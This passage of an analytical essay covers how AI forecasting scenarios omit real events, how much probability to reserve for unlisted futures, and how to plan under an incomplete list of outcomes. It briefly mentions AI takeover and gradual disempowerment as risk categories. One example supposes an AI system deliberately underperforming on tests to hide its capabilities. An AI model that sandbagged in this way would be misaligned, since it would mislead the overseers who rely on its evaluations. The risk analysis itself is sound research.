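The results also depend on which event is chosen from each development. The essay's part on government also describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *AI 2027* includes military contracts and a powerful AI company, but the company never refuses a military request. The British set has factors for who controls AI systems and what constraints apply to them, but no summary contains such a dispute. If this event replaced the export directive, each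 set would omit one more of the five events.

*AI 2027* would have done better on this check if the events had come from the start of the essay. Benaich reports there that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research on its models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The automation of AI research is the central idea of *AI 2027*, so the scenario would count as having named that event.

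A different reviewer might also have judged the British set more favourably. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes three very different events in its review of early 2025: a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, a Chinese chatbot from DeepSeek reaching the top of Apple's American download chart, and a $138 billion Chinese state fund for AI and other technologies. These happened before *AI 2027* came out, so they are a fair test only of the British set.

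The first two would probably count as implied. The controlled extreme of access includes higher spending and heavier use of computing power, and the "Wild West" scenario has many competing systems, some run by authoritarian states. The state fund would be expressible but not selected, since investment is a factor but no summary mentions public money on that scale. That gives one miss out of three, compared with three out of five on Benaich's list. A better check would combine several reviews by people with different interests and keep only the events that appear in at least two.

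### Hindsight and vague matches

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s. This can make an omission check too lenient or too harsh. A checker who has just read about the Hugging Face attack may see a warning of it in any sentence about hacking, or may blame authors for missing something that only looks obvious now.

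FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows how easily loose matches between a scenario and real events build up. In the scenario, new security rules lead to some employees who worry about AI safety being sidelined or fired. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timelines, compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label the whole of Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also noted that both cases involve the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government power over private industry. But officials in the scenario consider using the law to take data centres from weaker companies and give them to the leading one, whereas the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safeguards.

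FutureSearch acknowledged the differences and said it couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were. It still moved its forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031, partly because of such parallels. Similar themes can be evidence that a scenario describes the right forces, but they don't show that it included the event.

A checker can test a match by asking whether the opposite event would have fitted equally well. If Washington had ordered companies to share their best models with allies, that would also have seemed to match *AI 2027*, because US allies in the story do receive some access in the end. If no AI agent had broken out of a test in 2026, that would have seemed to match too, because the story's AI stays in its data centre. Both "implied" labels for *AI 2027* are therefore weak, and a strict checker who rejected them would count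 four misses instead of two.

Larger checks could measure this problem with invented events. An organiser would mix real events with invented ones of the same kind, such as a European court ordering a company to delete a model, and have several people label the list separately. If they label the invented events "implied" as often as the real ones, that label shows very little about what the authors foresaw. Labellers will recognise the most famous events, so less prominent ones would give a fairer test. The organiser should also publish every disagreement, because a label that two careful readers can't agree on shouldn't decide the score.

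### Dangers added to later lists

New ideas about what could go wrong can also reveal gaps in older lists. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about five ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A superintelligent system could take over, or many AI systems could gain influence and then turn against people. AI could pursue goals that are easy to measure until people lose the ability to steer society. AI could also worsen a war, or people could misuse it.

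In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described another danger, gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens, and people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that tries to seize power.

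The item on the 2021 list closest to gradual disempowerment is about goals that are easy to measure, and it came from a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It also ends with people slowly losing control, so a planner who took it seriously would have had some reason to prepare. But in that item the loss of control begins with AI pursuing the wrong goals, while gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted. Under the rules of the omission check, the outcome was implied but one route to it was missing. A planner who relied on the 2021 item might have worked only on giving AI the right goals. Carlsmith's estimate from the same year had a larger gap, because it covers only AI that seeks power and so leaves out gradual disempowerment entirely.

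Counting categories would exaggerate how much the older lists missed. Going from five dangers to six doesn't mean that the first list left out a sixth of the risk, because researchers may have split an old category or given part of it a new name. A new category is also only a proposal until something like it happens, so adding it doesn't prove that the old list was wrong. Someone who maintains a list of AI risks can keep dated copies and note whether each addition called for preparation that the previous version didn't.

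## How much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes

A forecaster who adds "anything else" to a list of outcomes still has to give it a probability. People tend to set that probability too low, so it helps to start from something they can count. The methods here are for lists of named futures, which can have gaps. No reserve is needed for a scale that covers every possible impact of AI.

### The record of similar lists

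The simplest estimate is the share of similar past lists that left out what happened, or *m*/*n* if *m* of *n* lists did. If a ministry finds 12 old technology forecasts with named options and clear results, and three of the results weren't on the lists, it would reserve 3/12, or 25%, for unlisted outcomes.

The estimate is very loose with so few cases, since three misses in 12 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If there had been no misses, the formula would give zero, which is hard to believe. One remedy is to add one imaginary miss and one imaginary success, which makes the estimate (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The ministry would then reserve 29% after three misses and 7% after none. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) traces this kind of "add one" rule to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814.

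For its forecast, the ministry also needs to know how often final outcomes fell outside the list. The small check of five events from 2026 found that two scenario sets gave no reason to prepare for two or three of them, but that doesn't justify reserving 40% or 60%, because none of those events rules out "slowed", "continued" or "took off" as the position at the end of 2030. Surveys that ask which description fits best can't provide the rate either, because some description always fits best.

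Few long-range lists of AI outcomes have reached their end dates, so the ministry would have to use past forecasts about other technologies to estimate how often the actual outcome is missing from the list. If AI changes faster than those technologies did, that estimate is probably too low.

### Kinds of event seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. They wanted to know how likely the next item in a sample is to be of a kind that hasn't appeared before. The Good-Turing estimate is

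chance of a new kind = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of items seen)

Suppose a reviewer collects 40 events that upset plans for AI and sorts them into kinds, such as chip shortages, export bans and court rulings. If six kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%.

This works because the next event is in much the same position as any one of the 40 events compared with the other 39. Six of the 40 are the only events of their kind, so each of those six would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

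If each event has a 15% chance of being of a new kind, the chance that at least one of the next ten will be is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The Good-Toulmin estimate, a related formula, predicts how many new kinds the next 40 events will bring. It takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If, besides the six kinds seen once, the reviewer has four seen twice, two seen three times, and one each seen four, five and 11 times, the next 40 events should bring 6 − 4 + 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 new kinds. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), this estimate can become unstable when the new batch is larger than the original sample, so 40 past events are a poor basis for predicting the next 200.

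Even for a single event, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/*n*, where *n* is the number of events observed. With 40 events, that means a typical error of up to 12 percentage points, so the reviewer can't confidently tell 15% from 5% or 25%.

The answer also depends on how the reviewer defines the kinds. If the kind with five events is "court rulings" and the reviewer splits it by subject into five kinds, 11 kinds appear once and the estimate rises to 27.5%. If the reviewer instead merges three of the six single events into "government intervention", the estimate falls to 7.5%. The reviewer should settle the definitions before counting, and put two events in different kinds only if they call for different preparations.

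The method assumes that events are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Neither is true of AI events. One war can cause a chip shortage, an export ban and a power cut, and the AI systems of 2023 could do much less damage than those of 2026. A better formula won't solve this. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimate of the unseen share is reliable for every possible source of events. Because AI keeps gaining abilities, 15% is more likely to be too low than too high.

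The same counting can show how complete a workshop's list is. Of the 39 objectives that the 12 Seagate executives listed, only three came from a single executive. Dividing three by 12 suggests that a thirteenth executive would have added a quarter of an objective on average, so that list was nearly complete. In a workshop on AI futures, the organiser might find that 20 futures were each named by only one participant and another ten by exactly two. Squaring the first number and dividing by twice the second gives the Chao estimate, which is that about 20 more futures are probably missing. This estimate covers only futures that similar participants would think of, so it leaves out any that nobody in the field can imagine.

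### Allowing for a flawed argument

Some forecasts come from a model or a chain of reasoning, and the reasoning itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a possible disaster gives the probability of the disaster only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

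P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI company's safety report puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.1%. A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the report contains a major flaw, in which case the chance of an accident would be 5%. The regulator's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. That is nearly six times the report's figure, and about 85% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw.

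Omitting a possibility is one way a forecast can be flawed. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. If every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would probably be retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in most of them. Many of these errors are harmless, so the rates don't directly give the chance that a conclusion is wrong. It may be easier to judge separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies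 it properly and whether the calculation is correct. If the regulator puts the chances of these at 97%, 95% and 98%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is about 90%.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A safety argument can be wrong even though its conclusion is right. For example, a collider in New York State had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. After the researchers corrected for this, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

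Some writers avoid the problem by assuming the worst. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment was wrong, and treats that chance as most of the upper limit on the risk. This is correct as an upper limit, but a regulator who used the same approach for the AI system would put the risk at just over 10% instead of 0.59%, and would probably never approve anything.

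Ord and colleagues agree that a possible flaw often makes an estimate less certain without making it higher. But if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher, so allowing for a flaw usually raises the estimate. The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. For example, a model might give AI takeoff a 20% chance when the right figure, if the model is flawed, would be 30%. A 10% chance of a flaw then raises the total only to 21%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions also helps, because both would have to fail.

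### Choosing a figure for 2030

For the forecast with three named options, the ministry should give most weight to the record of similar lists, because it shows how often the final outcome was not on the list. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how often new kinds of event will interrupt the ministry's plans. A flaw in the forecast's reasoning matters here only if it could put the outcome outside the list. The record of past misses already includes such failures, so adding a separate probability for them would count them twice.

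With a record of three misses in 12, reserving anything from 10% to 30% would be defensible. The ministry might reserve more for a later date and less if the options cover most of a clear scale. Before choosing a figure, it should give any outcome it can name, such as a halt in progress, its own line. The 20% in the worked example is reasonable for a list with known gaps, but nobody has measured it.

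### When the expected signs don't appear

The reserve should grow if the listed futures keep failing to show themselves. People who plan searches for lost hikers already calculate this. Let *u* be the probability that the hiker is outside the search area, and *d* the chance that a search would find someone inside it. In the rule that Hill sets out for search planners, the probability of "outside" after a failed search is

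*u* / (1 − *d* × (1 − *u*))

With *u* at 20% and *d* at 75%, the probability of "outside" is 0.20/0.40, or 50%. If the planners had started with *u* at 5%, it would be about 17%. Each failed search multiplies the odds of "outside" by 1/(1 − *d*), which is 4 here.

| Starting probability of "outside" | After one failed search | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
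| 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

Planners who start at 5% therefore need about one more failed search to reach the same conclusion as those who start at 20%, and those who start at zero never reach it. The table assumes that every search has an independent 75% chance of success, but if the hiker is unconscious under thick bushes, a second team using the same method will probably miss them too. Planners may also overrate their searches. If *d* is really 50%, the first failure should raise a starting probability of 20% to only 33%.

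Forecasters can do the same with AI scenarios by writing down early signs of each one in advance. For "slowed", the sign might be that the leading companies cut their spending on computing. For "continued", it might be that AI reliably completes software projects that take a person a month. For "took off", it might be that AI runs a leading company's research with little human help. Suppose a forecaster judged that the chance of seeing none of these signs by the end of 2028 was 50% if "slowed" was right, 25% if "continued" was right and 10% if "took off" was right. Suppose also that none of them has appeared by then.

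| Position at the end of 2030 | Before | After, if unlisted futures never produce the signs | After, if they do half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slowed | 24% | 27.5% | 35.7% |
| Progress continued | 40% | 22.9% | 29.8% |
| Progress took off | 16% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Anything else | 20% | 45.9% | 29.8% |

To get the last two columns, the forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing no signs, then rescales the results to total 100%. In the first of these columns, unlisted futures have no chance of producing a sign, just as a search has no chance of finding a hiker who is outside the search area. But an unlisted AI future could easily produce one of the signs. For example, companies might cut their spending because a war was about to close their computing centres. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the signs are in futures that nobody has described,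 and this estimate makes a difference of 16 percentage points.

### A hypothesis without definite content

Barnard's objection, that nobody can calculate how probable the evidence is under "something else", also troubles philosophers of science. Judging any theory with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires that probability, because the theory's rivals include theories nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), thought it was impossible to evaluate reliably. He recommended comparing the available theories instead, which doesn't require it. Abner Shimony had suggested in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all but give it no number.

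Neither approach helps a ministry decide how much to trust its whole list. In his work on "unconceived alternatives", Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, even when the evidence they already had supported those theories well. If he is right, being unable to think of other possibilities is not enough reason to be confident that a list contains the truth.

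In the debate with Barnard that Error Statistics reprints, Savage defended the catch-all, provided one could honestly consider it "rather improbable". The example of the missing signs shows why that condition matters. If the forecaster reserved 2%, the updated probability of "anything else" would be between 0% and about 6%, depending on what they assumed about signs in unlisted futures. With a reserve of 20%, the range would be 0% to 46%.

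In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book, and the only kinds they can think of are novels and poetry. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed also has evidence about whether today's will fail. De Canson adds that named options can be just as hard to judge. Someone with no training in physics may find "supersymmetry" as obscure as "some other theory".

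This reply works well for setting the size of the reserve, which is why past omission rates are useful. It is less convincing as a guide to updating the reserve on new evidence. A record of failed theories suggests that the true theory may not be on the list, but it doesn't show how likely a particular test result would be if an unlisted theory were true.

Forecasters can reduce that second problem by asking about one piece of evidence at a time. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for two physical theories and their combination. For each piece of evidence that these could explain, it includes a separate hypothesis that some other theory explains that evidence. Someone forecasting AI could ask, "If spending on computing falls, how likely is it that the cause is not on our list?" That is easier to answer than a question about all unlisted futures at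 once, because the forecaster can think about what usually makes companies cut spending.

A mathematical approach called universal induction avoids the catch-all by starting with every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). A hypothesis that someone thinks of later therefore already has a probability. But the method doesn't help with practical planning, because no general procedure can calculate *K* and nobody can write "governments ban large training runs" as a shortest program.

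### Giving a new option its probability

When someone thinks of a new outcome, the forecaster has to take its probability from elsewhere in the forecast. Suppose the forecast for 2030 reserves 20% for unlisted outcomes, and a colleague suggests that a treaty might close the largest computing centres. If the forecaster gives this 8%, it would naturally come from the reserve, which would fall to 12% while the three original options kept their probabilities. Without a reserve, all three would have to shrink, from 30%, 50% and 20% to 27.6%, 46% and 18.4%.

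In both cases "continued" stays two and a half times as likely as "took off". In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) developed a theory of decision-making in which the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities always stay the same as people become aware of new ones.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) adopt a similar rule in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, as part of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They describe a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella and gets five positives. She had considered only a clean kitchen, where each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and a careless one, where the chance is 20%. Five positives have a probability of 1 in 10 billion in the clean kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 in the careless one. If these were the only possibilities, the careless kitchen would now be almost certain. But five positives were so unlikely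 in either kitchen that she starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, so if she had thought all three explanations equally likely beforehand, contamination would now be 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. Even if she had thought it a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen, it would now be about three times as likely.

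Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that the inspector treat her probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list until a new hypothesis appears. They accept that this leaves her without an overall probability for any hypothesis. Reporting a forecast this way is honest, but a ministry that needs to know whether a risk exceeds 18% still has to choose how much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes.

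They leave the catch-all without a number because of a worry raised by the philosopher John Earman that if new theories keep taking their share from a fixed reserve, later ones will get almost nothing. If each takes half of what is left, a reserve of 20% gives them 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. A forecaster who uses a number can avoid this by re-estimating the reserve after each addition. An unexpected event is also evidence that more surprises are coming. If the reviewer's forty-first event is of a new kind, the Good-Turing estimate rises from 6/40 (15%) to 7/41 (17%).

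Keeping the old ratios is only a default. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give counterexamples in which a new possibility changes how people should read the evidence they already have. In one, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees them enter a friend's house and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. The affair should now look less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although both were on the original list.

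The same can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster gives "slowed" 24% mainly because the newest systems have scored poorly on tests, and then learns that a system might do badly on purpose to hide what it can do. The poor scores are now weaker evidence of a slowdown, so the probability of "slowed" should fall relative to that of "took off". Steele and Stefánsson allow that constant ratios may be right in more limited settings, such as a choice among rival scientific theories. A new option can also eliminate an old one, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to cover this. Before keeping the ratios constant, a group should ask whether the new option explains any of the evidence that favoured one of the old ones.

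Adding new options also makes it possible to cheat, even unintentionally, because anyone can write a scenario that fits what has already happened. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses a standard guarantee that forecasts will come to match the truth with enough data. An endless supply of false hypotheses tailored to past data could keep misleading the forecaster. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no advantage for fitting old data.

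That rule would be too strict for the inspector, since contaminated strips are an ordinary fault that she could have listed before the meal. It is a good rule for elaborate scenarios. If someone writes one in December 2026 that explains every surprise of the year, its probability should rise only if it also fits what happens in 2027.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider whether people can prepare for possibilities they can't yet describe. They doubt anyone can form an idea of *all* the other ways the world might be. But people can expect to discover something without knowing what it will be, as when they go to a film festival hoping to find a new genre. New technologies often bring such discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their own theory to people who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences.

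Steele and Stefánsson accept a catch-all for possibilities that a person suspects they have left out, and it can cover just one part of the list. "AI takes off by a route other than automated research or a human breakthrough" is easier to judge than "anything else" because it at least specifies the result. A forecaster could divide a large reserve of probability among several such limited catch-alls and keep only a small remainder for outcomes that fit nowhere else.

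### "Other" on forecasting platforms

Prediction markets face the same problem when someone adds an option after betting has started. Suppose a trader buys shares of "Other" at 20 cents each, and each share pays a dollar if none of the named options happens. Later the market adds "treaty closes computing centres", which traders price at 8 cents, and "Other" falls to 12 cents.

Suppose a trader holds 100 shares of "Other", worth $20, and the market then adds the signing of a treaty as a separate option. Manifold, which uses play money, designed its "Other" option so that the trader also receives 100 shares of the new option, and the two holdings are together still worth $20. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has run markets with unnamed slots that it can assign to new options later. "Other" covers fewer outcomes as the slots get names, so a trader who holds only "Other" could see the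 shares fall to $12 and then lose everything if the treaty is signed, despite having been right that something unlisted would happen.

The probability implied by the price of "Other" depends on how the market treats options added later. If holders of "Other" also receive the new options, the price estimates the chance that the outcome is missing from today's list. If the meaning of "Other" can narrow, the price estimates the chance that the outcome will still be missing when the market closes. That chance is usually lower, because people tend to add an option once it starts to look likely. A ministry that used this lower price to decide how much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes would probably reserve too little.

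A group that keeps its own forecasting records should follow the first rule. If members gave "anything else" 20% in 2026, someone adds the treaty in 2028, and the treaty then closes the centres, the group should score the 2026 forecast as having given that outcome 20%. Scoring it as zero would punish the members who left room for it. But the record should also show that nobody named the treaty in 2026, because the group will need to count that omission when it next sets a reserve.

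## Making decisions with an incomplete set

Planners have to choose policies while some futures are missing from their lists. A missing future matters only if adding it would change the decision. For example, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19. Adding another influenza scenario with slightly more deaths would have changed little, but a scenario with symptomless spread would have made mass testing look much more valuable.

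### How likely the missing futures have to be

Suppose a ministry has two plans for using AI. Under plan A, it runs all its services on one foreign model. Under plan B, it pays more to be able to switch between several. Plan A yields 10 in every listed future but loses 40 in an unlisted one, while plan B yields 6 in both. If the unlisted futures have a probability of *u*, the average result of plan A is

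10 × (1 − *u*) − 40 × *u* = 10 − 50*u*

This equals 6 when *u* is 8%, so plan B is better above that point. The ministry only has to judge whether *u* is above or below 8%, so officials who estimate it at 10% and 30% can agree on plan B.

The loss of 40 is also a guess, since nobody has described the future in which it happens. A different guess can change the threshold substantially.

| In the unlisted futures | Plan B is better when *u* is above |
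|---|---|
| A loses 40, B yields 6 | 8% |
| A loses 100, B yields 6 | 3.6% |
| A loses 10, B yields 6 | 20% |
| A loses 40 in half of them and yields 10 in the rest, B yields 6 | 16% |
| A and B both lose 40 | Never |

A cautious plan protects against unlisted futures only if it doesn't depend on the same things as the riskier plan. The last row is an example. If a treaty closed the largest computing centres, the ministry might lose all its models at once, and the extra money spent on plan B would be wasted.

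Leaving out the middle of a range can also change a decision. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that strategic thinking about AI has concentrated on extremes such as abundance and human extinction. Spending on resilience (the ability to limit and recover from damage) looks unimportant if AI brings abundance and is little help if it causes extinction. Jackson adds futures in which AI accidents are common and expensive but not catastrophic. In those, a country that limits the damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. His scenarios all assume large benefits from AI, so they don't test whether the same spending would be worthwhile if those benefits turned out to be small.

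### Starting from the plan's assumptions

Planners can also look for weaknesses in the plan rather than for more futures. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), by James Dewar of the American research organisation RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. The table applies the five steps of Dewar's method to plan A.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
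| List the assumptions behind the plan | The model stays available, its price stays affordable, and the law allows its use |
| Find those that would sink the plan if they failed, and that could plausibly fail | The model stays available |
| Choose signposts, events that would show the assumption weakening | The supplier's government drafts new export rules |
| Take shaping actions to help the assumption hold | Negotiate an agreement that guarantees access |
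| Take hedging actions in case it fails | Keep a tested open model on the ministry's own computers |

The open model, like the portable pumps at American nuclear plants, would help whatever caused the failure, so the method relies less on a complete list of futures. But the list of assumptions can also be incomplete, and the people who wrote the plan may be the least likely to notice. Someone from outside the ministry should therefore read the plan and write a separate list of its assumptions.

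### Searching computed futures

Robust decision making, also developed at RAND, uses computer models to find where plans fail. People start with several plans and run a model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions. If a plan fails in some of these futures, they look for what those futures have in common, change the plan and run the model again. In a conventional analysis, by contrast, people first agree on the probabilities of different futures and then choose the plan with the best average result.

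An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power. They selected 1,611 futures that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. Combining taxes and subsidies held up best across these futures, so people with very different expectations could support it.

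Such studies often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan for the same future. In the ministry's example, plan A has a regret of 46 in the unlisted futures, and plan B has a regret of 4 in the listed ones. An analyst who minimises the largest regret would choose B without using any probabilities, but would still choose B if the unlisted futures had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Analysts therefore often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below an acceptable limit. Like Polyscene's search, the count covers only futures that the model can produce.

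Little computational work of this kind seems to exist on AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which proposes building such models, reports no existing examples. It also warns that think tanks using the same model could all overlook the same events, whereas their mistakes now differ more.

### Testing AI policies by hand

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same idea to AI without a computer model. They first chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether harm is intended, and then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this for four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. They fixed the features in advance because a hand-picked set of scenarios can distort a plan. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning, 12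 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The team then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried for setting priorities. If that result held up, a government could start preparing before its officials agreed on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

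The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, and the researchers treat the rankings as illustrations. Four of the five rules agree partly because they use the same minimum score for effectiveness. The fifth rule does not use that minimum, and it produced a different ranking.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026) tests more familiar policies. Seven staff members judged over 40 options for Europe against CFG's five AI scenarios and kept 20 that did well across them. One was a unified European capital market, which they considered critical if a few companies dominate AI but less urgent if progress slows. The staff also recorded where each option might backfire, and CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of them saw a serious risk.

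This filter is useful, but it covers only the futures CFG listed. If small models on ordinary laptops end up doing most of the useful work, Europe might regret building special zones for large computing centres, another of the 20 options. A second team with its own scenarios could test the options against futures like that.

CFG also warns against picking individual options from the package, because missing parts could undermine the whole. But its staff scored each option separately, and CFG acknowledges that this method doesn't capture how the options depend on one another. If Europe needed all 20 and each had an independent 90% chance of adoption, the chance of adopting the full package would be 12%. The assumption that governments will adopt nearly everything deserves as much testing as the individual policies, especially since CFG rates the capital market's political prospects as low.

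### Writing a policy into a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy test it by writing a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government or company would behave as the story requires.

The proposal describes six weaknesses that this can expose. A policy may be little more than an appealing phrase, such as "democratic development of AI". It may rest on a bad analogy with earlier technologies, have a goal whose consequences nobody has thought through, or assume that people will act against their own interests. Its parts may also contradict each other, or it may miss the main problem. For example, "win the race with China" leaves out what the winner would do during a one-year lead.

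In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this story as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It found a contradiction in its draft, where the two governments agreed to pause AI development even though much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. The group added an urgent programme to develop that technology, which also changed the policies it wanted governments to pursue first.

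A story in which a policy succeeds shows that the policy could work under the conditions the writer chose, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and considers becoming too attached to one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Writers can also make the test too easy by giving every leader sensible motives. One reader of the proposal objected that governments sometimes act on pride or impulse. A fairer test would have a critic write a second story that starts from equally plausible conditions and in which the policy fails.

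### Early signs and a date for revision

Planners can revise a plan as new evidence arrives if they have decided what to watch for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider scenarios with slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for research led by Claude had reached 26% in August 2026. Leading research may not be the same as automating it, so a ministry using the second sign as a trigger would need to settle the definition before the figure nears 50%.

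Governments need different signs to decide when to start different policies. Sarma and colleagues would tie security rules to what AI systems can do, even before their release, and would tie help for workers to observed changes in jobs and wages. But a government can't create a retraining system in the month unemployment rises, so it has to build some of the capacity earlier.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that badly chosen triggers can cause false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, or missed alarms, which let harm build up. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios. The organisers could then find incompatible plans before a crisis. They would also need to add new scenarios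 regularly, or everyone would coordinate around the same incomplete list.

The signs planners choose to watch for are based on the futures they listed, and may never appear in a future they missed. A plan therefore also needs a fixed date for reviewing the list, even if none of the signs has appeared. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. A review every six months, with a named person responsible for calling it, would be a reasonable start.

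### Keeping a way back

Revision is useful only if the planner can still change course. Suppose the ministry has a plan C, which uses the single foreign model but keeps contracts short and staff trained on an alternative. It yields 9 in the listed futures and loses 10 in the unlisted ones. C is better than A when *u* is above about 3%, and better than B when *u* is below about 16%. At 8%, where A and B both average 6, C averages about 7.5.

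Governments can keep similar options open in AI policy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither country would have to accept limits yet, but an agreement would be quicker to reach if they later wanted one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also recommends early regulation that officials can scale up and adjust as conditions change.

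Flexibility has drawbacks too. Companies may not invest under rules that could change every six months, and a short contract usually costs more per year than a long one. Some choices can't be reversed, such as releasing a powerful model that anyone can download. The case for waiting is stronger there, because a developer that waits can still release the model later.

### The dispute over probabilities

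Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. Shell, the oil company that made scenario planning famous, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they assume a complete list of outcomes that don't overlap. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, describes the traditional view that scenarios show possible futures, not likely ones, and that managers should prepare for each. Planners also worry that a figure like 17% looks more precise than anyone can be, and that managers will prepare only for the scenario with the highest number. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, adds that probabilities based on past frequencies have well-known weaknesses as guides to the future.

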